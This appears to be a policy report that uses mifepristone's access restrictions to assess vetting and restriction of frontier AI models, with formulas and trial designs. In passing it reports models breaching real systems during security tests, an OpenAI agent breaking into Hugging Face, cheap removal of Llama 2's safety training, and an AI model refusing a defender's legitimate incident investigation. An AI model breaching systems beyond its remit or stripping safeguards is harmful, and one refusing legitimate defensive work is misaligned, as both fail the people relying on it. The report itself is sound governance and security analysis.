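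OpenAI has acknowledged a technical problem with its identity verification. It fixed the problem, withdrew access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Its explanation implies that some members got access without a proper identity check, but not that any of them misused the models.

Other harms came from inside the companies. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents did not depend on customers' access, so even perfect vetting of customers would not have prevented them. Amodei's limits on employees' use of a new model come closer to addressing this danger than any vetting of outsiders does.

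### What attackers are using

The best recent account of attackers' choices is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 24, 2026), by three specialists at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend themselves online. It describes attacks in which AI agents carry out many of the steps. The agents run on "agentic offensive frameworks," software that lets a language model search for weaknesses, try to exploit them and adjust its approach when an attempt fails. Security teams built such frameworks to test their own defenses, and attackers have adopted them.

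Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes their low cost largely to the availability of the frameworks and of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a hosted model, and a reseller lets people use such a model without opening an account in their own name. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

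Open-weight models and resold access get around developers' controls in different ways. An attacker with an open-weight model needs no permission and leaves no record with its developer. An attacker who buys resold access still uses the company's computers, so the company may spot the pattern of use and close the account, but it has checked someone else's identity. Stuart Worby similarly used an accomplice to obtain mifepristone from a clinic.

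The NCSC's account doesn't prove that restrictions on models like Mythos pushed attackers toward open ones. The agency doesn't say that these attackers had wanted a restricted model or that a developer had turned them away. It says they were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker. They gained speed, persistence and lower costs, all of which a mediocre model can supply. Many of these attacks would probably have happened even if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone or had never built it.

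It is safer to conclude that restricting the strongest models leaves a large category of AI misuse unaffected. According to the NCSC, ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and for now the frameworks' network activity is conspicuous enough to detect easily.

The size of the rise is uncertain as well. In September, Martin reported record numbers of software patches but no comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were discovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise to September.

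These accounts may be compatible. AI could be finding many new flaws that nobody has attacked yet, while attackers use other AI systems to exploit old ones. Victims also report attacks late. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who cited the November 3 account to argue that restrictions were holding attacks down, or the November 24 account to argue that they had failed, would be relying on figures that changed within a month.

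Figures from security companies have the same problem. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms say AI is causing more attacks than they can handle, but others in the industry disagree. A firm's workload also depends on how many of its competitors are at capacity and how worried its customers are.

How long a restriction can hold back capable attackers depends on how far open-weight models trail hosted ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and lag the strongest public models by some months overall, though the gap may be wider or narrower for a particular skill such as exploiting software flaws. They are further behind the models that companies have not released. The lag hardly matters for attackers who need only the abilities that the NCSC describes, because open-weight models are already good enough.

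### Changing the model instead of the access

Developers of open-weight models can't vet their users, but they can change what they publish. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported that month in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

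Most of the improvement over the predecessor survived the removal. The score rose by 48 points, compared with the 57.5 it would have risen otherwise. But the failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. That could matter in an attack where every step has to succeed, although an agent that can retry easily may lose little more than time.

Like the reformulated OxyContin tablet, this is a change to the product, so it reaches every user, including those who would have lied to get past a vetting process. It needs no identity checks or logs. It also affects defenders as much as attackers, since neither can apply for a stronger version. Unlike a tablet, a model can be retrained by its users, so an attacker with suitable data might restore some of the missing knowledge. The test score is for the model as Moonshot built it and doesn't measure how much work retraining would take.

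Moonshot made the weights public on November 4. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The removal evidently left the model competitive at other work. The NCSC dates the start of the rise in attacks to September, so the model came out too late to have affected it.

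### A trial with beginners in a biology laboratory

Biology has a randomized trial, which cybersecurity lacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

The trial varied access to AI help itself, so its results help show how much a restriction could achieve. If a model doesn't help beginners do dangerous work, keeping it from them prevents no harm. Random assignment also avoids the mismatched groups that weakened many of the mifepristone studies.

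But 153 people is a small sample for ruling out an effect. Suppose the trial had two equal groups and 10 percent of people without AI finished the tasks. The share with AI would have to reach about 28 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial could easily have missed a doubling, which would be alarming if the tasks led to a weapon.

The models also date from mid-2025, and by December 2026 several generations had replaced them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos-class models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did so better than specialized protein models, without specific training for the task. Gene therapy uses this virus, but the company warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous one. For that reason, Fable 5 sends most biology questions to a weaker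 model, whereas earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set about biological weapons.

Anthropic also based the broader rule on its concern about well-resourced groups. A trial with novices can't measure that risk, since trained scientists may gain more from a model than beginners do, or may need it less. Success at predicting a virus's shell on a computer also doesn't show that anyone could build the virus. A restriction on biology questions might therefore prevent much more harm today than the trial implies, or still very little if beginners are stopped by the skilled lab work rather than a lack of instructions.

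## Deciding what carries over from mifepristone to AI

No published author seems to have used mifepristone patients' outcomes to judge restrictions on AI. The closest is Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño warns that an FDA-style agency for AI could punish companies the government dislikes, and links to a Cato post on mifepristone as an example of a politically motivated drug review. That post is about political pressure on the FDA and patients' freedom to make their own medical choices. Neither piece uses the studies of patients treated with and without the in-person rule. This report's comparison between mifepristone and AI is therefore a new inference, and it could fail at several points.

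### Eight differences between a pill and a model

Someone might argue that because patients fared about as well without the in-person rule, the public would fare about as well without restrictions on AI models. The last column shows which way each difference between mifepristone and AI would mislead that person.

| Feature | Mifepristone | AI model with dangerous abilities | How the drug evidence misleads |
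|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Mostly the patient who takes it | Mostly people other than the user | Makes an AI restriction look less valuable |
| Risk without any restriction | Low and fairly well measured | Uncertain, and different for each ability | Makes a restriction look less valuable if the ability is dangerous |
| Users' honesty | Most patients gain by answering truthfully | Attackers gain by lying | Makes light checks look more reliable |
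| Substitutes | Misoprostol alone, surgery, informal pills | Rival models, open-weight models, resold access | Either way, depending on the ability |
| Copying | Someone has to make and ship every tablet | Anyone holding the weights can copy them | Makes a mistaken release look easier to undo |
| Visibility of harm | Hospitals treat patients and keep records | Victims may not know that an attacker used AI | Makes a lack of reports look more reassuring |
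| Worst outcome | A patient's death | Many deaths at once, or the failure of systems that millions use | Makes an AI restriction look less valuable |
| Cost to legitimate users | Delay, travel and abortions forgone | Flaws that defenders miss, which also expose their customers | Makes an AI restriction look cheaper |

Most of these differences suggest that an AI restriction could prevent more harm than the in-person rule did. But a good enough substitute for the restricted capability, or a large enough burden on defenders, could outweigh all the other differences.

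Who is harmed also affects which arguments apply. The Cato Institute's post defends patients' right to take risks with their own health, an argument that has little force when an AI user takes a risk and a stranger gets hurt. The contrast is weaker for people who regard an abortion as a death, because they believe mifepristone also harms someone other than the person who takes it.

Remote screening for mifepristone relies on what patients report. Most patients have good reason to be accurate, because a patient who gives a false date for her last period mainly endangers herself. An attacker who lies about why they want an AI model risks little more than a rejected application, so the good results of no-test protocols are not evidence that a questionnaire would keep attackers out.

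Copying matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. In May 2026, American courts suspended the mailing of mifepristone and allowed it again within three days, but no court could suspend and restore access to published weights in this way.

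A hosted model is much more like the drug in this respect, as Anthropic showed when it shut off Fable 5 and later restored it. But a rival with access can use distillation to train its own model on the hosted model's answers, and closing the account afterward does not remove what the rival's model has learned. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains that distillation can involve huge numbers of unauthorized or deceptive queries.

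### "Removing the rule did no measurable harm, so AI restrictions are useless"

The premise is roughly right for common complications, but the studies could have missed a modest increase in rare ones and could not detect covert poisoning. The conclusion fails mainly because such studies can't measure rare disasters.

Mifepristone harms patients one at a time and at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can learn a good deal about the risk to the next few thousand patients by studying the last few thousand. Harm from AI could be much harder to measure. If, to use invented numbers, unrestricted access to a model created a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, it would cause an average of 200 deaths a year. But there would be an 82 percent chance of no attack in ten years (0.98^10), so a researcher who followed the model for a decade would probably report no measurable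 harm.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the underlying mistake the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. They note that regulators tested banks' resilience before the 2008 financial crisis, but not against a severe enough fall in house prices.

The conclusion also leaves out the safeguards that remained after the FDA dropped the in-person rule. Prescribers still had to be certified and to screen patients for ectopic pregnancy. The drug evidence supports the narrower claim that removing a restriction may do little harm when the remaining safeguards cover the same danger. For an AI model, the harm from no longer vetting users depends on whether vetting stops attackers whom the classifiers would miss, and nobody has published a test of this.

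### "The drug is safe, so its history teaches nothing"

People who count abortions as deaths would reject the premise. Even those who accept it are judging with hindsight. When the FDA restricted mifepristone in 2000, it had much less evidence than it has now, and AI developers today are in a position similar to the FDA's in 2000.

Lessons about a restriction can carry over between products that are not equally dangerous, and the main mistake is to assume they can't. Mifepristone's low complication rate doesn't show how dangerous a hacking model is. But in both cases, researchers have to count the people who leave the restricted channel and the people who go without. This also applied to OxyContin, which was far more dangerous than mifepristone. Researchers who had followed only OxyContin users would have missed the rise in heroin deaths.

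A good safety record would also be as ambiguous for Mythos as it was for mifepristone in 2013. If nobody detects a major attack using the model, the restriction might have stopped attackers, or few attackers might have been able to use it well anyway.

### Counting the attackers who switch

The harm sum for mifepristone needs one change for deliberate misuse. A patient who goes around a restriction may face more danger, whereas an attacker who does so may become less effective. The share of harm that a restriction avoids is then:

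**Harm avoided = share blocked × (1 − share of those who switch × effectiveness of the substitute)**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 attackers would each do one unit of harm if they had access to a restricted model, and vetting blocks 900 of them. In one scenario, 60 percent of the blocked attackers switch to a substitute that is half as effective. In the other, 90 percent switch to one that is equally effective.

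| Attackers | Weak substitute | Equal substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Get the restricted model anyway | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Switch to the substitute | 540 × 0.5 = 270 | 810 × 1 = 810 |
| Give up | 360 × 0 = 0 | 90 × 0 = 0 |
| **Total harm** | **370** | **910** |
| **Harm avoided** | **63%** | **9%** |

The developer would see the same 900 blocked attackers in both scenarios. A count of blocked users is therefore almost no evidence of how much harm the restriction prevented.

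The restriction can even increase harm, because a developer can catch some attackers who use its hosted model but not those who run an open-weight model on their own computers. If this made the open-weight model 1.2 times as harmful as the restricted one, and 90 percent of blocked attackers switched to it, total harm would rise by about 7 percent.

Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 are professionals who account for 900 of the 1,000 units of harm, and the restriction stops none of them. Permanently stopping 90 percent of the other 950 would remove 855 attackers but prevent only 9 percent of the harm. If professionals could already build a weapon without the model, the amateurs might matter more, because the model would give them an ability they lacked.

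*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically models the difference between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal an AI model's weights, copy its abilities or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, so withholding a model can stop many of them even when it barely slows sophisticated attackers.

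### What excluded defenders lose

An access restriction also keeps the model from people who would have used it to prevent attacks. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff." It argues that restricting a capability becomes easier to justify as the potential harm grows, as other defenses weaken, and as developers get better at restricting only misuse.

The most direct evidence about defenders comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing. It compares 13 large American organizations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's terms barred from it. The organizations with access more than doubled the number of security flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month per organization, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. They also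 disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws.

The outside researchers whom software companies pay to find flaws did not have the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favored companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This was also displacement, but it was helpful because it sent skilled people to software that Mythos had not reached.

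Mosk also found that the share of the favored companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent. The share fell because disclosures more than doubled while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same, so the drop does not show that any attacks were prevented. The result is still reassuring, because publishing so many flaws could have helped attackers and apparently did not. Mosk suggests that defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered.

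Mosk acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. Anthropic chose the participants, Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, and a fix protects nobody until users install it. The study measures what access did for defenders, so it cannot show what attackers would have done with the same model.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders in an emergency. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. This is a single case, but it shows a defender switching to another model, as a blocked attacker might.

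According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and other companies signed a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Some of the signatories publish open-weight models or sell the chips that run them, so they have a commercial interest in wide access. The leading developers of closed models, which have the opposite interest, were not among the original signatories.

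The attacker calculation can include this loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the defenders shut out by the restriction would have used the model to prevent 300 units of harm. The terms "weak" and "equal" substitutes keep their earlier meanings and apply to defenders as well as attackers.

| Substitutes available | Attackers' harm avoided | Defenders' protection lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
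| Weak for both | 630 | 210 | +420 |
| Equal for both | 90 | 30 | +60 |
| Equal for attackers, weak for defenders | 90 | 210 | −120 |

When both sides have the same substitutes, better ones reduce the restriction's benefits and harms by the same proportion. The restriction becomes harmful on balance here only when attackers find good substitutes more easily than defenders do. That could well happen, because a criminal can buy resold access or use stolen weights and a hospital's security team can't. But defenders can apply for vetting, and each one admitted reduces the restriction's harm. OpenAI's program had grown to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026).

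Timing matters as well, because even an equal substitute takes a while to find. In Commey's model, the chance that someone is still without a substitute falls steadily:

**Share still without a substitute after *t* years = e^(−*t* ÷ average wait in years)**

Nobody has measured how long attackers and defenders would wait for a substitute for the model, but Commey assumes an average of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. On those assumptions, 39 percent of the sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute after one year. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have helped a larger share of the defenders than of the sophisticated attackers, but it would also have helped nearly all the opportunistic attackers.

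The model also shows that a head start helps defenders only if they deploy the AI system before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With a two-month head start and the same assumed wait for attackers, a defender who needs six months on average to deploy the system has about a 26 percent chance of doing so in time. If deployment takes one month on average, the chance is about 82 percent. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

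### The case for regulating AI like a drug

The in-person rule governed how patients got a drug that the FDA had already approved. Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" concern the earlier decision of whether a company may release a product at all. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe," like a drug. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for a similar system in October 2026.

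The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends that regulators approve general-purpose models before they go on the market. Developers would have to prove that their models are safe, so the public would not have to prove them unsafe after harm had occurred.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) praises how much information the FDA gets from companies, though it takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. A company can't sell a drug without testing it first, so the FDA's power is greatest before approval and drops sharply afterward. For example, Carpenter and Ezell cite evidence that five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

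Mifepristone shows a limit to this argument. The approval process produced good evidence about the drug but little about the in-person rule, because everyone who received the drug lawfully was subject to that rule. An approval process for AI could likewise establish what a model can do but not whether vetting its users prevents attacks.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that drug approval depends on conditions that AI doesn't yet meet. A drug regulator can identify the product, knows which harms to look for and can see whether the company ran its tests. Users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, whereas a molecule stays the same. A thief could also use a model that its developer never released, while there is little danger that someone will steal and use a failed drug. Approval before sale might therefore come too late for AI, and regulators might have to approve the training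 of large models too. Developers in other countries could also avoid the rules.

They don't conclude that approval is impossible. The 1906 federal drug law gave officials no power to block most new drugs, and the modern system took decades to develop. European regulators eventually moved toward stricter American standards, though one might have expected countries to compete by loosening theirs.

AI Now proposes to address the problem of general-purpose models by regulating particular uses, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and works. That makes sense for software that reads medical scans, but it does little about deliberate misuse, since an attacker won't submit a hacking tool for approval.

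Tiered access comes closer to mifepristone's REMS. Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Models of limited ability would be open for learning, more capable research models would require registration and identity checks, and vetted organizations would get recorded access to the most powerful models. Regulators would assign models to tiers using evidence from developers. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that companies commit in advance to when they will grant or revoke each group's access. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) calls for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models before release, with early access for trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

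Toh and Jain acknowledge that tiers would not eliminate misuse. The fentanyl program, which nobody enforced, did little to stop deliberate misuse. Enforcement needs money, and Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, at $15 million. The FDA had $7.2 billion in 2024, though it also oversees food and medical devices.

### The case against

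*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay replying to Hassett, argues that the FDA is too cautious because people blame it for harmful drugs but not for deaths that occur while a useful drug awaits approval. It calls those deaths an "invisible graveyard." Its main example is the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe did, and didn't approve for high blood pressure until 1978.

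Mifepristone's history partly supports this objection, since FDA reviewers left waiting times and travel distances out of their evidence on the in-person rule. But the essay exaggerates the likely delay for AI. It contrasts models that last 10 to 15 months with drugs that take 10 to 15 years to develop, and those years include laboratory work and trials as well as the FDA's review. The essay also accepts early access for cybersecurity defenders, which would still require someone to decide who qualifies.

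Another objection is that approval favors large companies, which can pay lawyers and withstand long delays. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high compliance costs could have this effect and suggests lighter requirements for smaller developers. But leaving the decision to AI companies doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners were mostly very large firms, and Mosk's results suggest that they gained a considerable advantage in security.

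AEI, a conservative think tank, objects that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks can be measured, while a language model's risks include "unknown unknowns." Carpenter and Ezell have a similar concern. The objection is a strong argument against expecting an approval to guarantee safety, but a weaker one for letting developers release what they like, because they can't measure the unknown risks either.

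Mifepristone's history lends some support to Londoño's worry about political pressure, since appointees twice overrode FDA scientists to keep restrictions on the drug. Londoño also warns that companies could gain influence over the AI agency that regulates them. Yet Londoño considers the current American approach to AI worse in some respects than a formal FDA-style process. The government suspended Fable 5 without a published standard or an expert report, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the order lifted. Sexton, who favors mandatory vetting, makes much the same complaint about the episode.

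A formal process also leaves a record that outsiders can examine. *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* could reconstruct the agency's reasoning because federal law gives the public a right to request government documents. The public has no similar right to read Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal discussions about who should get access.

Regulators other than the FDA could also serve as models for overseeing AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the government might soon agree on something like FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers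 under government supervision.

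## Designing an AI access restriction so that its effect can be measured

Whichever regulator serves as the model, someone has to check whether a restriction on AI access works. The law behind mifepristone's REMS requires drug companies to assess their own restrictions, and federal reviews have documented how well those assessments have worked.

### What the law requires of a REMS

The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* requires a manufacturer to assess its program within 18 months of approval, within three years, and in the seventh year. Each assessment must cover how far the program is meeting each goal or whether the goal or the restriction should change. The FDA can end this schedule after three years if it judges that the drug's serious risks are understood and under control.

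The law also limits the "elements to assure safe use," the category that included the in-person rule. Each element must be in proportion to a specific serious risk on the drug's label, and the FDA has 30 days to publish an explanation of how the element will reduce that risk. The elements must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access," particularly for people in rural areas and others who have trouble getting health care. But the law sets no numerical limit on the burden, and the FDA applied this test to mifepristone in 2021 without measuring it.

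The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, has reviewed these assessments at least twice. The first review, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data*, is the 2013 investigation that Ramachandran and Morten cited. It found that few programs met all their goals. The other programs did not necessarily fail, because many assessments were incomplete and the FDA had no reliable way to judge whether a REMS worked. The FDA could ask companies for data on effectiveness but could not require it. The inspector general recommended that the FDA seek that power, and closed the recommendation as implemented 12 years later.

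The second review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA’s Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), covered the fentanyl program and a larger one for long-acting opioids. The larger program was supposed to reduce addiction, overdose and death. Manufacturers reported that harm and prescribing had fallen, but the FDA found that both had been falling before the program began, so it could not attribute the declines to the program. The FDA asked for better methods only five weeks before the companies submitted their next assessment, which used the old methods again. In 2018 the FDA changed the program's goal to educating prescribers, which is easier to measure but doesn't show that anyone is safer.

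In the fentanyl program, manufacturers surveyed prescribers about the dangers of switching patients between products instead of checking how they switched them. Only 59 percent of prescribers knew what the drugs were approved for, and the FDA's reviewer could not tell whether the rest were unaware of the approved use or disregarding it. The agency waited until 2016, more than four years after the program began, to ask for a comparison of patients' opioid tolerance before and after it. Fleischman and colleagues later made that comparison with Medicare claims data that had existed all along.

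The steps below are meant to avoid these failures. They use the example of an imaginary developer whose model writes exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) only for vetted users. A regulator could require the same steps.

### Step 1: Name the harm and the mechanism

The developer writes down which harm should fall, by how much, and why. "Less misuse" is too vague to test. A testable prediction is that fewer criminals will get working exploits, either because they will fail an identity check or because those who could pass it won't apply, since the developer would have their names on file. The first mechanism would produce many failed applications and the second would produce few applications from criminals, so the developer should choose between them before seeing any data.

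If the restriction fails, the likely reason is that its goal has shifted from reducing harm to completing activities, as happened in the opioid program. A sign of this shift would be a progress report that counts the people vetted but no longer mentions attacks.

### Step 2: Record a baseline

If the model is already on sale, the developer can measure misuse for several months before restricting it. For a new model, the developer can use the previous model's misuse rate as a baseline, or track something outside the company, such as how soon attackers exploit newly published flaws. The developer needs a series of measurements from before the restriction, because a single one would not show whether a decline had already begun.

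A change in detection can also make the baseline unsuitable for comparison. If the developer installs a better misuse classifier on the day the restriction starts, recorded misuse may rise even as actual misuse falls. The developer can check for this by continuing to run the old classifier on a sample of new traffic. If only the new classifier's count has jumped, the increase is probably due to better detection rather than a change in users' behavior.

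### Step 3: Stagger admission or draw lots

When more qualified people apply than the developer can admit at once, it can choose who goes first at random. It can hold one lottery and keep the losers waiting for months, which gives a long comparison between the two groups, or admit everyone in random waves a few weeks apart, so that late entrants lose less protection. Researchers have already randomized part of an access program, mifepristone's Patient Agreement Form, according to RAPS.

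If Anthropic had randomly split the 150 or so organizations that joined Project Glasswing in June 2026 into two admission waves, Mosk could have compared the first wave with the second instead of comparing American companies with Chinese and Russian ones.

Such a lottery measures what legitimate users gain from access and lose by waiting. It shows little about attackers, because few would be among the qualified applicants. To study attackers, the developer would have to randomize the vetting, giving some applicants a lighter identity check than others. This is defensible only for capabilities whose occasional misuse does limited damage.

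The comparison is most likely to fail because of spillover. Organizations in the first wave may fix software that the waiting group also uses, or share the model's findings with it. If so, the waiting group's security will improve soon after the first wave starts, and the comparison will understate the benefit of access. Staff may also give well-connected applicants access early, and then the two groups will differ in size or past security record from the start.

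### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose the developer randomizes the identity check, and 0.25 percent of the users admitted under the stricter check later misuse the model. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 0.5 percent under the lighter check, testing at the 5 percent level. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates, the usual formula is:

**People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

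The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

**7.85 × (0.00249 + 0.00498) ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 9,400**

The trial therefore needs about 18,800 people, about three times as many as the CHAT telehealth study had, and only about 70 of them would misuse the model.

The calculation assumes the developer detects every misuser. If the developer detects only one in five, the observed rates are 0.05 and 0.1 percent, and each group needs about 47,000 people. OpenAI's program had thousands of verified individuals, so several companies would probably have to pool their data.

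Measuring an effect on a common outcome takes far fewer participants. About 90 organizations per group would be enough to detect a rise from 50 to 70 percent in the share that patch severe flaws within a month. Splitting Glasswing's June intake in half would produce groups of nearly that size. A developer can therefore measure how much a restriction hampers defenders much more easily than how much it hampers attackers.

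### Step 4: Log refusals and follow the people refused

The developer should record each refusal and have people review a random sample to estimate how many of the refused requests were malicious. It can then check whether refused users rephrased the request, applied for vetting or stopped using the service, and pay some of them to answer a survey. This follow-up wouldn't work if the developer silently weakened answers, because users need to know that they were refused. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for traffic is too short to follow anyone for several months, but a developer could keep a minimal record of each refusal for longer.

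Attackers are unlikely to answer a survey honestly. Suppose 400 of 1,000 refused users reply, and 40 say they switched to another company's model. The true share is 4 percent if none of the other 600 switched and 64 percent if all of them did. A range that wide shows that follow-up has failed, and reporting only the 10 percent among those who replied would hide that failure.

### Step 5: Watch the substitutes

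The developer can run the same exploit-writing tests on each major rival or open-weight model when it comes out. It can also track the price of resold access, which should rise if the restriction makes legitimate accounts harder to get. Finally, it can ask firms that investigate attacks to tell it which models the attackers used.

Investigators will miss many substitutes, partly because a developer gets no feedback after publishing a model's weights, as Toh and Jain note. If attacks traced to hosted models fell while attacks that investigators cannot trace to any model rose, that would suggest attackers had switched to substitutes. To check whether attacks are changing for unrelated reasons, the developer can track a crime that needs no exploits, such as simple email fraud.

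### Step 6: Keep the reporting when relaxing the restriction

An AI developer that widens access should keep the same reporting rules and definitions for a fixed period afterward, perhaps two years, and relax one condition at a time. The FDA cut back reporting on mifepristone in 2016 at the same time as it widened access. The developer could also plan to briefly return a random group of users to the old rule, which would give cleaner evidence than the court-ordered reversals of mifepristone's in-person dispensing rule in 2020 and 2021.

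If reporting lapses, the number of reports will fall while an independent measure, such as the number of insurance claims for cyberattacks, stays level. Officials may then mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

### Step 7: Fix the decision rule in advance

Before the results come in, the developer should publish what it will do for each possible outcome. The thresholds here are only examples for the trial of a lighter identity check.

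| Result after six months | Decision |
|---|---|
| The best open-weight model passes at least 90 percent of the exploit tests that the restricted model passes | Loosen, because attackers have a good substitute |
| Misuse under the lighter check is at most 0.2 percentage points higher, even at the top of the 95 percent interval | Loosen by adopting the lighter check |
| Misuse at least doubles under the lighter check, and the interval excludes no change | Keep the stricter check |
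| Testers with false identities often pass the stricter check, and open-weight models lag far behind | Tighten |
| The interval is too wide to decide | Keep for six more months with more users, then end the restriction unless the developer publishes a reason to renew it |

The last row is most likely to apply. Without it, each side will treat unclear data as support for its own position, as happened in the mifepristone litigation. A developer restricting a much more dangerous ability could reasonably choose the opposite default and keep the restriction until there is good evidence against it. The rule fails if a developer changes its goals or thresholds after seeing the results.

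### When one event would be a catastrophe

For rare events, the number of people needed in each group to detect a doubling is roughly 23.5 divided by the starting rate. If one user in a million would cause a disaster, each group would need about 23.5 million users. Nobody could justify a trial in which about 70 disasters had to happen before there was a result. Attackers also influence one another in a way that patients mostly don't, because one who finds a working method can publish it. Even a long period without a disaster is therefore weak evidence about the next year.

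Researchers can instead estimate the parts of the earlier formula for harm avoided: the share of attackers blocked, the share of blocked attackers who switch to a substitute, and how effective the substitute is. To estimate the share blocked, the developer can hire red-team testers to apply for access with false identities and plausible cover stories, then count how many get in. The follow-up in step 4 gives a rough range for the share who switch. To estimate how effective the substitute is, the developer can randomly assign testers either the restricted model or the best open-weight model and compare what they achieve on harmless versions of the same tasks.

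Suppose vetting blocks 80 percent of attackers, and 70 percent of those switch to a substitute that is 60 percent as effective. The restriction then prevents about 46 percent of the harm, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.46. If a new open-weight model raises the substitute's effectiveness to 90 percent, the restriction prevents only about 30 percent. The developer would have to repeat the tests after every major release to notice this change.

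These are shares of an unknown total. The developer can get some idea of that total from the number of attempts it detects, if it corrects for those it misses. For example, if its classifiers catch a quarter of the testers' malicious requests, and staff confirm that 50 flagged requests from real users were malicious, users may have made about 200. The true number could be much higher, because skilled attackers may be better than the testers at avoiding detection.

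Near misses, where luck or a last safeguard prevented serious harm, can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents from 2026 involving models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. But we can't calculate a rate from a list of publicized incidents, because companies and journalists may not discover or disclose the others.

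### What the incident-reporting laws capture

Two state laws require developers to report some incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
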